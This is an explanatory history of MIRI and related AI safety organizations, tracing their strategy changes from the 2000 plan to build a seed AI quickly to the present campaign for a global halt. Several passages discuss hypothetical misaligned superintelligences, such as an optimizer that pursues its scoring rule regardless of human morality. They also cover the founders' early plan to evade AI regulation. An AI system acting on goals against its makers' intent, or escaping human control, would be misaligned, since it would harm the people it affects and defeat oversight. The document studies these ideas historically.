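# How early AI safety organizations changed their strategies, and why

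## The organizations, their first ideas, and how to judge a change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders originally wanted to build such an AI themselves, as fast as they could. MIRI has changed its strategy about six times since then. Other groups formed around it and often drew different conclusions from the same events.

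*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which dates from seven months before the founding, records the founders' first intentions in detail. It describes how to bring about the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the technological creation of an intelligence greater than the human one. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, was the most likely thing to wipe out humanity, and that a smarter-than-human AI had to arrive first to prevent it. The plan treated governments mainly as an obstacle. It said supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, evade the rules if they passed, and bear in mind that the programmers might have to move to Australia or even China.

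MIRI now wants governments to do what Yudkowsky then feared. MIRI writes on its website that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to "stop AI development altogether" until researchers know how to give such an AI the right goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. In the spring of 2026, MIRI published an op-ed urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). That November it opened a public campaign, *Do not accept*, which invites people to add their names against the "terms" that AI companies have set for everyone else. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, relays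 plans to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

### The organizations and the mailing lists

Many of the people involved first met by email. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins got to know each other on the Extropians list, a discussion list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. SL4, a smaller list for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to rate how strange a future a person can discuss without alarm. Subscribers to the two lists debated the Singularity Institute's ideas before the institute had an office or much of a budget.

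The Singularity Institute stayed tiny for years. In 2004 an appeal in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, sought donors to match gifts of up to $10,000, so that Yudkowsky could have "a subsistence salary" while working on theory. The first matching donor had pledged $2,000. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. It sold the conference and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, an unrelated teaching organization, and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Twenty years after the appeal, MIRI spent $6.5 million in a year, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

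The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It worked on many of the same questions through academic posts and publications until Oxford closed it in 2024. *The Singularity Wars*, an early 2013 insider's guide to these groups, credits it with research that rivaled MIRI's and in some ways surpassed it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the Singularity Institute split off in 2012, teaches people to reason and decide better. In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, does policy work and runs public campaigns.

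### The basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. MIRI has long worried about what comes just after it. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. Its evidence is past automation, in which computers that could do a task at all usually came to do it much better and faster than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The analogy has a weak point, since much of science and politics lacks Go's fixed rules, clear winner and unlimited easy practice.

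In 2000, Yudkowsky's intended route was a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it far exceeded human ability. It would start out less intelligent than a person, but each improvement to its program would make it somewhat better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky expected programming to be its natural first skill. Humans have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, so he called a human programmer "a blind painter". An AI with a built-in sense for code would first help people debug their software and later rework its own. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in game-playing and computer chip design.

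Whether the process takes off depends on how much each round of improvement yields. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, however long the system runs. If each round brings twice the gain of the one before, the total has no such limit, at least until the system runs short of something else, such as hardware. In 2000, nobody knew which case would be closer to reality.

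A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated its likelihood at length on a blog in late 2008. Hanson expected slower growth spread over many competing firms, while Yudkowsky thought that one system might race ahead of everyone. If a hard takeoff is likely, a small team can decide the future of the world by finishing first, and nobody will have time to correct that team's mistakes. If progress is gradual and spread out, regulators and rivals can react along the way, and a plan built around one brilliant team loses most of its point. Belief in a hard takeoff makes the first superhuman AI enormously important, but it can support either the rush to build in 2000 or the call for a halt now, depending on the goals one expects that AI to have.

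That is the subject of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The Singularity Institute first treated it at length in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for humanity. A seed AI rewrites itself many times, so its good intentions would have to survive every rewriting. According to MIRI's own history, the term "alignment" came into use more than a decade after MIRI first turned to the problem, so calling the institute's 2003 work "alignment research" applies a later term to it.

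### MIRI's strategies since 2000

| Years | Main strategy |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2003 | Build a seed AI as fast as possible |
| 2003 to 2006 | Work out how to make a seed AI friendly before building it |
| 2006 to 2012 | Build a community and a donor base through conferences, essays and training in reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Do mathematical research on alignment and draw other researchers into it |
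| 2017 to 2020 | Pursue a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, mostly in private |
| 2021 to 2022 | Look for another plan and publish a very pessimistic view of the situation |
| 2023 onward | Persuade governments and the public to halt the development of superhuman AI |

The rows make the changes look more clear-cut than they were. In April 2001, for example, the institute's stated aims included both speed and safety. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* still gave its long-term purpose as building the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI, but also mentioned Friendly AI as a subject of study and as a cause that the institute was starting to "evangelize" to other AI projects.

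Sources therefore give different dates for the first change. MIRI's published history places the change of mind between 2000 and 2003, and its leaders have elsewhere named 2003. Wikipedia gives 2005, the year the institute moved to California. One could also defend 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, or 2007, when the institute first put the word "safe" into its official mission.

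The date when the institute turned to safety affects which explanations are possible. Peter Thiel, an investor, led his first fundraising drive for the institute in the winter of 2005 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. If the turn came in 2005, Thiel's money and the institute's Silicon Valley neighbors are both possible causes, but if it came by 2003, neither can have caused it because the institute didn't have them yet. The earlier date has better support, since *Creating Friendly AI* and the 2004 appeal for Yudkowsky's salary both show that the institute was working on the theory of Friendly AI before it left Atlanta.

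### Evidence, social causes and four tests

People change a strategy because they learn something or because their circumstances change. Here, "evidence" means a new argument, research result or outside event that bears on whether a strategy will work. A "social cause" is a change in funding, leadership, staff, reputation or community opinion that changes a strategy, whether or not it bears on the strategy's merits.

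Neither label settles who was right. A new argument can be a bad one, and a new director can bring a better plan. The two also mix. When a possible donor publishes a criticism, the criticism may be sound, and the prospect of the donor's money is a reason to act on it even if it is not. Four questions help to pull them apart:

1. Did the organization write down its reason at the time?
2. Did the change follow the evidence, or did it follow a change in money, leadership or audience?
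3. Did others with the same information change too?
4. Did the change cost the organization money or status?

A reason written down at the time cannot have been adjusted to fit later events. *The Plan to Singularity* contains a small example. Yudkowsky had wanted volunteers around the world to write the AI's core as open-source software, which anyone may read and alter. Within months of founding the institute, he added a note at the top of the document dropping that idea in favor of a private research team, because a better understanding of seed AI might make the job possible with fewer resources. The note is good evidence of what he thought in 2000 and 2001, but he may also have changed his plan because he now had an institute that could raise money for a private team. His stated reason also looks weaker now, since no such team ever built a seed AI.

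The order of events is limited evidence of why a strategy changed, because changes in leadership and strategy tend to happen close together. MIRI got a new chief executive or executive director in 2011, 2015 and 2023, and changed its strategy in 2013 and 2023. A new leader may bring in a new plan, or a board that has already changed its mind may look for a leader who agrees. Only documents from before the appointment can distinguish these explanations, and they are often private.

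Comparison with other groups is, in principle, a stronger test. If an outside event was strong evidence, other groups that saw it should have moved in the same direction. When only one organization moves, it may have had private information, started from different beliefs about the problem, or responded to something internal. Agreement counts for less when groups share people and donors, as these do, because they may all be following the opinions of the same few people. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, among the donors who have given at least $500,000. Anna Salamon, a founder of CFAR, has sat on MIRI's board for about a decade.

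An organization that gives up money or standing to change course probably believes its stated reasons, since it had a motive to carry on as before. But neither such a sacrifice nor an increase in donations shows whether the change is right. A fall in donations after a change may also have other causes. Contributions to MIRI fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024, the first two years of its turn to policy. But they had already dropped to $1.6 million in 2022, and 2021 was an exceptional year because of large gifts in cryptocurrency.

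### What each kind of source can show

Mailing list archives preserve what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. In *SITE*, the message that announced his plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". That May, in another message headed *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the same list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Someone recalling the period later would probably misjudge that confidence. But the archives hold public statements to a sympathetic audience, many of them by one man, and contain little about private conversations with donors.

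Retrospectives fill the gaps, but interested parties write them. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the president's letter describes the institute as a leader since 2000 "in studying the impact of advanced artificial intelligence". That description omits the institute's original aim of building one. In November 2026 MIRI said it had warned of extinction from superintelligent AI "for over two decades", which is fair for the years since about 2003 but leaves out the earlier ones. The history on MIRI's website is more candid and gives the original goal as accelerating progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Such admissions usually deserve more trust than boasts, but they still call for some caution. Many of MIRI's supporters admire people who change their minds, so an account of correcting an early mistake doesn't hurt MIRI's reputation with them.

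Tax filings are the best source on money and official purposes. American charities must file a form every year, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the missions that the institute entered on it. From 2000 to 2006 the purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2010 the institute added the aim of fostering a research community. By 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building one was the last item on a list, to be done only "as necessary". These changes are informative, but official wording is a poor guide to when strategy changed. The same phrase covers all the years from 2000 to 2006, although the institute first changed its strategy during that period. In late 2024, well after its turn to policy, the institute still had a page of organizational goals that called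 for a theory of "extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs".

Interviews fall in between. They are dated, and some took place close to the events, but the speaker is answering someone else's questions, often from memory. Memory can fail even on very simple matters. *The Singularity Wars* says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil served on the Singularity Institute's board in the years up to 2010. A commenter who had consulted the minutes of board meetings replied that there had been a misunderstanding with the executive director, and that Kurzweil did not know he was a board member for most of his time on the board.

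## From building AI as fast as possible to making it safe first, 2000 to 2003

Yudkowsky worked out the Singularity Institute's first strategy publicly on the Extropians list, over almost two years before the institute existed. In September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design for a seed AI made of "domdules", or domain modules, each dealing with one kind of subject matter. The following June, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) called building this AI his "lifegoal" but said that, besides designing it, somebody also had to make sure there was an internet capable of running it and a community of programmers capable of writing it.

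*The Plan to Singularity* followed six months later and largely addressed that problem. Yudkowsky proposed to begin with Flare, a programming language in which a program could carry notes about its own workings for other programs to read. Aicore, the basic architecture of the AI, would come next and start out as the debugging tool. If it saved businesses money, an industry would grow around it and pay for many of the improvements. The last project, Elisson, would turn the best version of Aicore into a true seed AI, and the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days to run it. Yudkowsky also wanted a nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement for the new AI to use.

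Yudkowsky asked for little money to do this. He estimated that about $100,000 would get two programmers started and $300,000 would fund the project for at least three years. He expected no substantial number of users for four years, which left six for everything else. He could have built early versions of the AI without Flare, but he put Flare first because it was easier to write than the AI and far easier to explain. He also thought a small organization needed some successes along the way. He admitted he felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI. The institute launched Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. By the launch, Yudkowsky had already decided that the AI industry might be unnecessary, so the language had lost part of its original purpose.

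### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky had two arguments for hurrying. One was about morality, and it went roughly like this:

1. Either some goals really are worth pursuing, or nothing matters at all.
2. If nothing matters, no choice is better than any other, so a planner can ignore that case.
3. If some goals really are worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover which ones, and will do so better than people can.
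4. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
5. Any superintelligence will therefore do what is right, whoever builds it and however they build it.
6. About 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could put an end to that, so each day of delay costs lives.

Ignoring the case where nothing matters works like a bet. Suppose there is a probability p that something matters, and that building the AI sooner would then bring a gain of V. If nothing matters, the gain is zero. The expected gain is p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV, which is positive however small p is. By this reasoning, doubts about morality could never count against the project, and someone who sees only a 1% chance that life has a meaning should still build the AI.

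Correspondence from the time shows a belief that a smart enough mind finds the truth for itself. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) assured the list in March 1999 that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) also wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos, which he saw as a duty, is "to become or create our successors".

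The other argument was about the race with nanotechnology, and it required little trust in the AI. den Otter (1999), a list member who opposed the plan, quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, while the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off was 2020. In his reply, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded that a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligent being, might turn out hostile. But he argued that a swarm of self-replicating machines would certainly kill everyone, and that the world was practically certain to get one or the other. He concluded that people should create a Power "as fast as possible", almost regardless of the odds that it would be benevolent.

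That argument can survive without the claim that intelligence brings morality, but it still assumes that the makers' care has no effect on whether the AI is good. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of finishing before a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the finished AI is good. If care has no effect, haste raises the first chance without changing the second, so it is always better. If care matters a great deal, haste can be much worse. In an invented example, a team that rushes has a 60% chance of finishing before a nanotechnology catastrophe and a 1% chance that its AI is good, which makes 0.6% overall. A slower team with chances of 20% and 30% would have 6% overall, which is ten times better.

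List members attacked both arguments in 1999. Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" were not the only possibilities, because a goal might have value only to the person who holds it. This is a serious problem for the bet. If people's goals matter to them, the outcome in which an AI finds no universal purpose and kills everyone no longer counts as zero, because the AI has destroyed something of value to them.

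In July den Otter called the plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, answered that he had used almost exactly those words about attempts to slow the Singularity down, and reminded the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity. The next day den Otter (1999) replied that the Singularity was by far the more destructive of the two, and that hurrying it was like using a nuclear weapon against a riot. In December another member, Kate Riley, asked what would happen if the AI decided, perhaps by mistake, that the human race should not exist. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, began his answer by saying such a mind was "no more a big computer program than a human is a big amoeba", a comparison that does not settle what the mind would want.

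### Friendliness as a precaution

The institute was using the word "friendly" within months of its founding. In October 2000, it asked on its website whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity, and answered yes "with respect to our proposed AI design", adding that otherwise the institute would not exist. Its best guess was that the AI would pass the human level around 2008 or 2010. The passage is preserved in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the institute's early confidence.

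The founding mission on the institute's tax forms already includes the word "Friendly", although MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes the original aim as speed. Both can be true, because in 2000 the institute expected the AI it already planned to build to be friendly, so this aim added no time to its schedule. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted a safe goal system in the later versions of Aicore, but wrote in an appendix that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity it got. The wording on the forms may also partly reflect a later view, since a charity founded in July 2000 would normally have filed its first annual form in 2001, when Yudkowsky was already working on the theory of Friendly AI. MIRI's account is the better guide to the founders' priorities in 2000.

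*Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001, while the institute still planned to build the first superhuman AI itself. In this nearly book-length work, Yudkowsky ruled out safety measures that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because an AI that kept improving would outgrow such measures. He also told designers to assume that people could not restrain the AI by force. He now thought engineers would have to make the AI good through the way they organized its goals, and no longer expected goodness to arrive automatically with intelligence.

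Much of the old confidence remained. Yudkowsky considered a skeptic's scenario in which an AI turns the whole solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem, killing everyone. He replied that everybody who hears the story can tell that this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgment might avoid it without any compromise in its design. He also claimed that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. The weakness in his reply is that an AI could understand perfectly well that people would be horrified and still have no reason to care.

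Yudkowsky later judged this period harshly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of autobiographical posts, he describes himself in 2001 as repairing his strategy whenever someone challenged it and finding new reasons for the same plan. *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), a readers' guide to the series, explains that Friendly AI began as a contingency plan and gave him a line of retreat. He could add the precaution without admitting that the original plan had been wrong. This made the precaution easier to adopt, but it also delayed his asking what the original plan would have done. By his later account, the institute in 2001 still meant to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

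### Power without morality

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a chapter about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while a person can look ahead and test a plan in the imagination. He then found a third case in a science-fiction story he was working on, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The story featured a physical effect that reached back through time and forced a particular outcome to happen, without any mind involved. If C had to happen, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B.

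He looked for what the three cases had in common. Each narrows the future to a small subset of the possible futures, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and a "utility function", a rule that scores each outcome. It takes the action that leads to the highest score. Greater intelligence gives it a better model and a more thorough search for actions, but doesn't change the scoring rule. With a different rule, the same model and search would lead to a different future.

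The failed premise was that a mind will do what it knows is right. An optimizer could learn everything about human morality and use it only to predict what people will do next. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the error further back, to the unexamined idea that "right" means whatever argument would compel every possible mind. If no such argument exists, a superintelligence can understand the best case for sparing humanity and still not be persuaded by it.

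Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design, if it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything it could ever reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably this is because an AI that has not yet discovered its purpose will keep collecting whatever is useful for any purpose.

When Yudkowsky published this account in 2008, a commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process in this sense, including the human mind. Roko had also seen no evidence that minds that rewrite themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not maximize a utility function but still held to the insight. The old premise that every superintelligence will be good remains false despite the objection, because one possible kind of powerful, amoral AI is enough to refute it. But the objection is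 relevant to how dangerous careless work would be, since that depends on the kinds of mind programmers are likely to produce. Yudkowsky thought that only a very small share of possible designs would lead to good outcomes. That may well be correct, but the idea of an optimization process does not prove it.

### The decision to stop

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates Yudkowsky's full recognition of his mistake to late 2002. For years he had argued that the risk of a fundamental error was worth taking, partly because projects that cared nothing for safety would otherwise build AI first. He now thought that only his ignorance had let him argue this way, since someone who does not know the rules cannot work out the penalty for breaking them. He also thought that having the best available project offered no protection if it was still not good enough. He decided to go no further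 until he positively knew it was safe, and to work on what he did not yet understand.

Yudkowsky found it embarrassing to tell others in the field that he wasn't ready to write code. Researchers who hoped to build AGI respected working code, and gave some credit to anyone who promised to write it once funded. Some of them had raised venture capital by promising returns within five years. They also understood people who worked on narrower AI because nobody knew how to build a general one. But they had no accepted role for someone who intended to build an AGI, admitted that he couldn't yet, and was trying to find out what he was missing. Code was how they told a serious project from the billions of people who don't know how to build an AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that if you say "I'm not ready to write code", "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". He added that he had absorbed this attitude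 himself, and that fear of what others would think was only part of his reluctance to admit he wasn't ready.

Messages from the time show that well-wishers applied the same pressure. In April 2001 Arctic Fox (2001) passed on to the Extropians list an appeal from another member, Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems. Tymes wanted Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for others to build the AI, and feared that it would otherwise stay "forever a dream". Tymes thought there was a small chance that how Yudkowsky handled a sudden burst of publicity would decide between a Friendly AI by 2010 and an unfriendly one around 2030.

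The attitude persisted in 2008. One reader joked "show us the code" in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, and another thought it "batty" to suppose that anyone could think very hard, solve the problem and only then implement the answer. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected more carefully. He expected people who studied friendliness without a concrete AGI design to miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky would probably not build one first.

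Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for a team not to finish an unsafe AI, but it does not address Legg's worry about everyone else. If a careless team finishes first, a careful team's theory helps only if it is ready in time and the careless team is willing to use it. When Yudkowsky stopped, he removed one source of danger, but the other teams could continue. In 2003 he argued over whether governments could slow them down.

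### Memory and the mailing lists

The 2008 posts are the fullest account of the change, but Yudkowsky wrote them about six years afterward as lessons in how to think, a purpose that suits a story with a clear error and a clear awakening. He acknowledged that he was not sure of the order of events, or even the year, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. A commenter who remembered the period put most of the change about a year earlier than he did, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared "in late 2000 or early 2001". Version 1.0 dates from June 2001, though drafts circulated before it. The two memories are compatible if the commenter was recalling when Yudkowsky began to take safety seriously, and Yudkowsky was recalling when he stopped preparing to build AI.

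In a message of 9 December 2002, which another commenter found, Yudkowsky still preferred AI to human enhancement, mainly because nobody would pay for enhancement on the necessary scale while computers kept getting faster. The message does not show whether he had already decided to stop.

A message on SL4 two years later is much more useful. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now allowed himself only algorithms that he understood, and everything had to fit into a complete theory. He had also learned "the hard way" that a project has to be adequate and that being the best counts for nothing, which is a central lesson of the 2008 post. The message confirms that he held the new view by 2004, but not that he reached it in late 2002.

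It also contains an earlier explanation of the original mistake. Yudkowsky was warning Corwin that people who keep defending a point come to care about it more than about the right question. He thought he would have been just as wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences if members of the Extropians list hadn't kept bothering him about it. He suspected that the cause was arguments from earlier in his life. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, got used to defending intelligence against it, and later used the same defense for machines, where it did not apply. The readers' guide to the 2008 posts gives a slightly different reason, that he had been rewarded in the past for believing that intelligence matters more than experience or wisdom. Both explanations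 attribute the belief partly to social influences, though outsiders can't check either explanation.

In 2008 Yudkowsky remembered believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, but in March 1999 he had told the list that a hostile one was possible and that he would take his chances. He may have held both views, one as a conviction and the other as a reply to critics. This would fit *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he says that he could acknowledge a danger for years without its ever seeming real to him. He had therefore already acknowledged by 1999 that a superintelligence might be dangerous, and in 2002 he came to think that a carelessly built one almost certainly would be.

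### Applying the four tests

Yudkowsky wrote down his reasons for part of the change as it happened. *Creating Friendly AI* explains in detail why he thought in 2001 that an AI's goals needed deliberate design. His reasons for stopping are less certain, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the 2004 message and the 2008 posts.

An argument changed Yudkowsky's mind, and most of its parts had been available for years. Biologists had long understood that natural selection produces ingenious designs without caring about anything, and Fabulich had found a flaw in the moral reasoning in 1999. Yudkowsky reexamined his old plan only after a story he was writing for other reasons gave him a different way of picturing the problem. No new money, leader or audience seems to explain the change. He set the institute's technical direction before and after it, and Thiel's first fundraising drive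 was three years away. There was no new observation either, since no AI had misbehaved and no experiment had failed in a revealing way.

Few others made the same change. In 2004 he told Corwin that he had never seen another AI researcher change a plan to make room for safety. Even Bostrom, who already took the danger seriously, favored speed. In a 2002 paper, which *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* also quotes, he warned that superintelligence had dangers of its own but still thought it "desirable" to get it early, since it would reduce other risks, including those from nanotechnology. To favor delay, a person also had to believe that careful work beforehand would greatly improve the odds, and that the time it took would not be fatal. The optimization argument supports the belief that careful work would help, but has little bearing on whether there was time for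 it.

The change lowered Yudkowsky's standing among people who wanted to see code, but probably by less than he suggested. The institute had no AI under construction to give up. People he respected, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had also spoken well of *Creating Friendly AI*, so thinking about safety could earn him some credit.

A less flattering explanation is that the project had stalled. The institute had little money and was about to cancel Flare, and saying it was not ready to build AI was more dignified than admitting it was unable to. This may have made the decision easier, but it does not explain well the form the decision took. A founder who wanted to save face could have used a better excuse, that he was ready to write code and was only waiting for funding.

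## Why regulation and human enhancement were turned down, 2003 to 2011

After 2003 Yudkowsky still intended the Singularity Institute to build the first superhuman AI, but only once it had a theory of how to make that AI safe. The institute would have to finish the theory, write the code and launch the AI before a less careful team built one that worked by chance. In a video posted online in 2011, he explained why his institute had to do this: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Participants quoted this line in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), a post by a computer engineer who had argued against the plan since 2004.

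The AI also needed a goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrated his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky called box B Fred's "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

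The AI was to do the same for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the young AI was to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky also meant the arrangement to be provisional. The AI would use humanity's extrapolated volition to determine what should replace the arrangement, which might be no AI at all.

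MIRI later called this kind of machine a sovereign AI, meant to act on its own judgment across the whole world, guided by humanity's values. (About a decade later it turned to a task AI, which would carry out one limited job under human direction.) Yudkowsky chose such an indirect goal partly out of fairness. The programmers were "ordinary shmucks", he wrote, and had no right to a larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted a way to recover if the programmers' moral ideas were mistaken. But he thought the hardest problem was getting an AI to pursue any goal in the sense its makers meant, rather than choosing the goal. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

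Fred can open the box to check that his helper was right, but nobody could check an AI's account of what all of humanity would want that way. Yudkowsky saw the danger in people making such claims about each other, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a properly designed AI could go further than a politician, but the public would have had to take a small team's word that the design was good enough.

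### The argument with Bill Hibbard

A year earlier Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had argued that the public should not have to trust anyone's good intentions. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to two mailing lists on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) disputed two claims in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. The first was that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The second was that regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make their AI friendly.

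Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas and wealthy organizations to buy, copy or seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The owners would choose the AIs' goals, which meant profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement could make these owners protect everyone's interests, by getting laws passed and an agency set up to monitor AI development. He compared such laws to those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

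Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, so the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that nobody yet knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values, so people who fought over which values it should have were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He thought a team that did know how would find it fairly easy to choose values that were fair to everyone. He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposal, and rejected them all.

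| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | What his disagreement depended on | How the assumption looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | Whether AIs will have goals of their own | Partly right: most people use AI as a tool, but developers also build agents that work for long periods with little supervision |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Partly on a hard takeoff, in which one insight could put a team far ahead | Largely right |
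| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone improves at about the same rate | A hard takeoff | Right so far, though a takeoff may still come |
| It is easy to give an AI whatever morality one likes | How hard alignment is | Wrong |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Governments being unable to judge a design | Wrong, and developers cannot do it either |
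| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and conflicts of interest over them matter more than developers' competence | Mostly on governments being unable to judge a design | Partly right: officials can understand a choice such as how fast to go, but competence matters a great deal |

The list was not quite fair to Hibbard, who wrote on 26 May that he did expect machine intelligence to shoot up very quickly in the end, but only after years or decades of slower progress. Ben Goertzel had suggested that the whole argument depended on the speed of the takeoff, and Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late if the takeoff was fast enough. He didn't want regulation immediately, because he thought it would do more harm than good while nobody was close to real intelligence. He thought politicians would act once machines began to surprise people.

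Hibbard's forecast about hardware was very accurate. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on the data centers where they train and run their most powerful systems, and huge numbers of people hold personal conversations with those systems, as he also predicted. Yudkowsky feared large computers too, but his reason was that "truly insane amounts of computing power" might let people produce an AI without understanding what they were doing. His concern has also held up well, since developers train their systems on enormous amounts of data and do not fully understand what goes on inside them.

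The two men were still arguing about AI morality in June 2006. Hibbard wanted to train AIs to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky answered with an old and possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because that fitted the photographs equally well. Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to rule the world would hardly mistake a smiley face for a person. Today's AI systems easily tell the two apart, which supports Hibbard's point about recognition. But an AI that recognizes happiness won't necessarily pursue it, and nobody has a reliable way to make it do so. Yudkowsky was right about this problem, which matters more for safety than recognition does.

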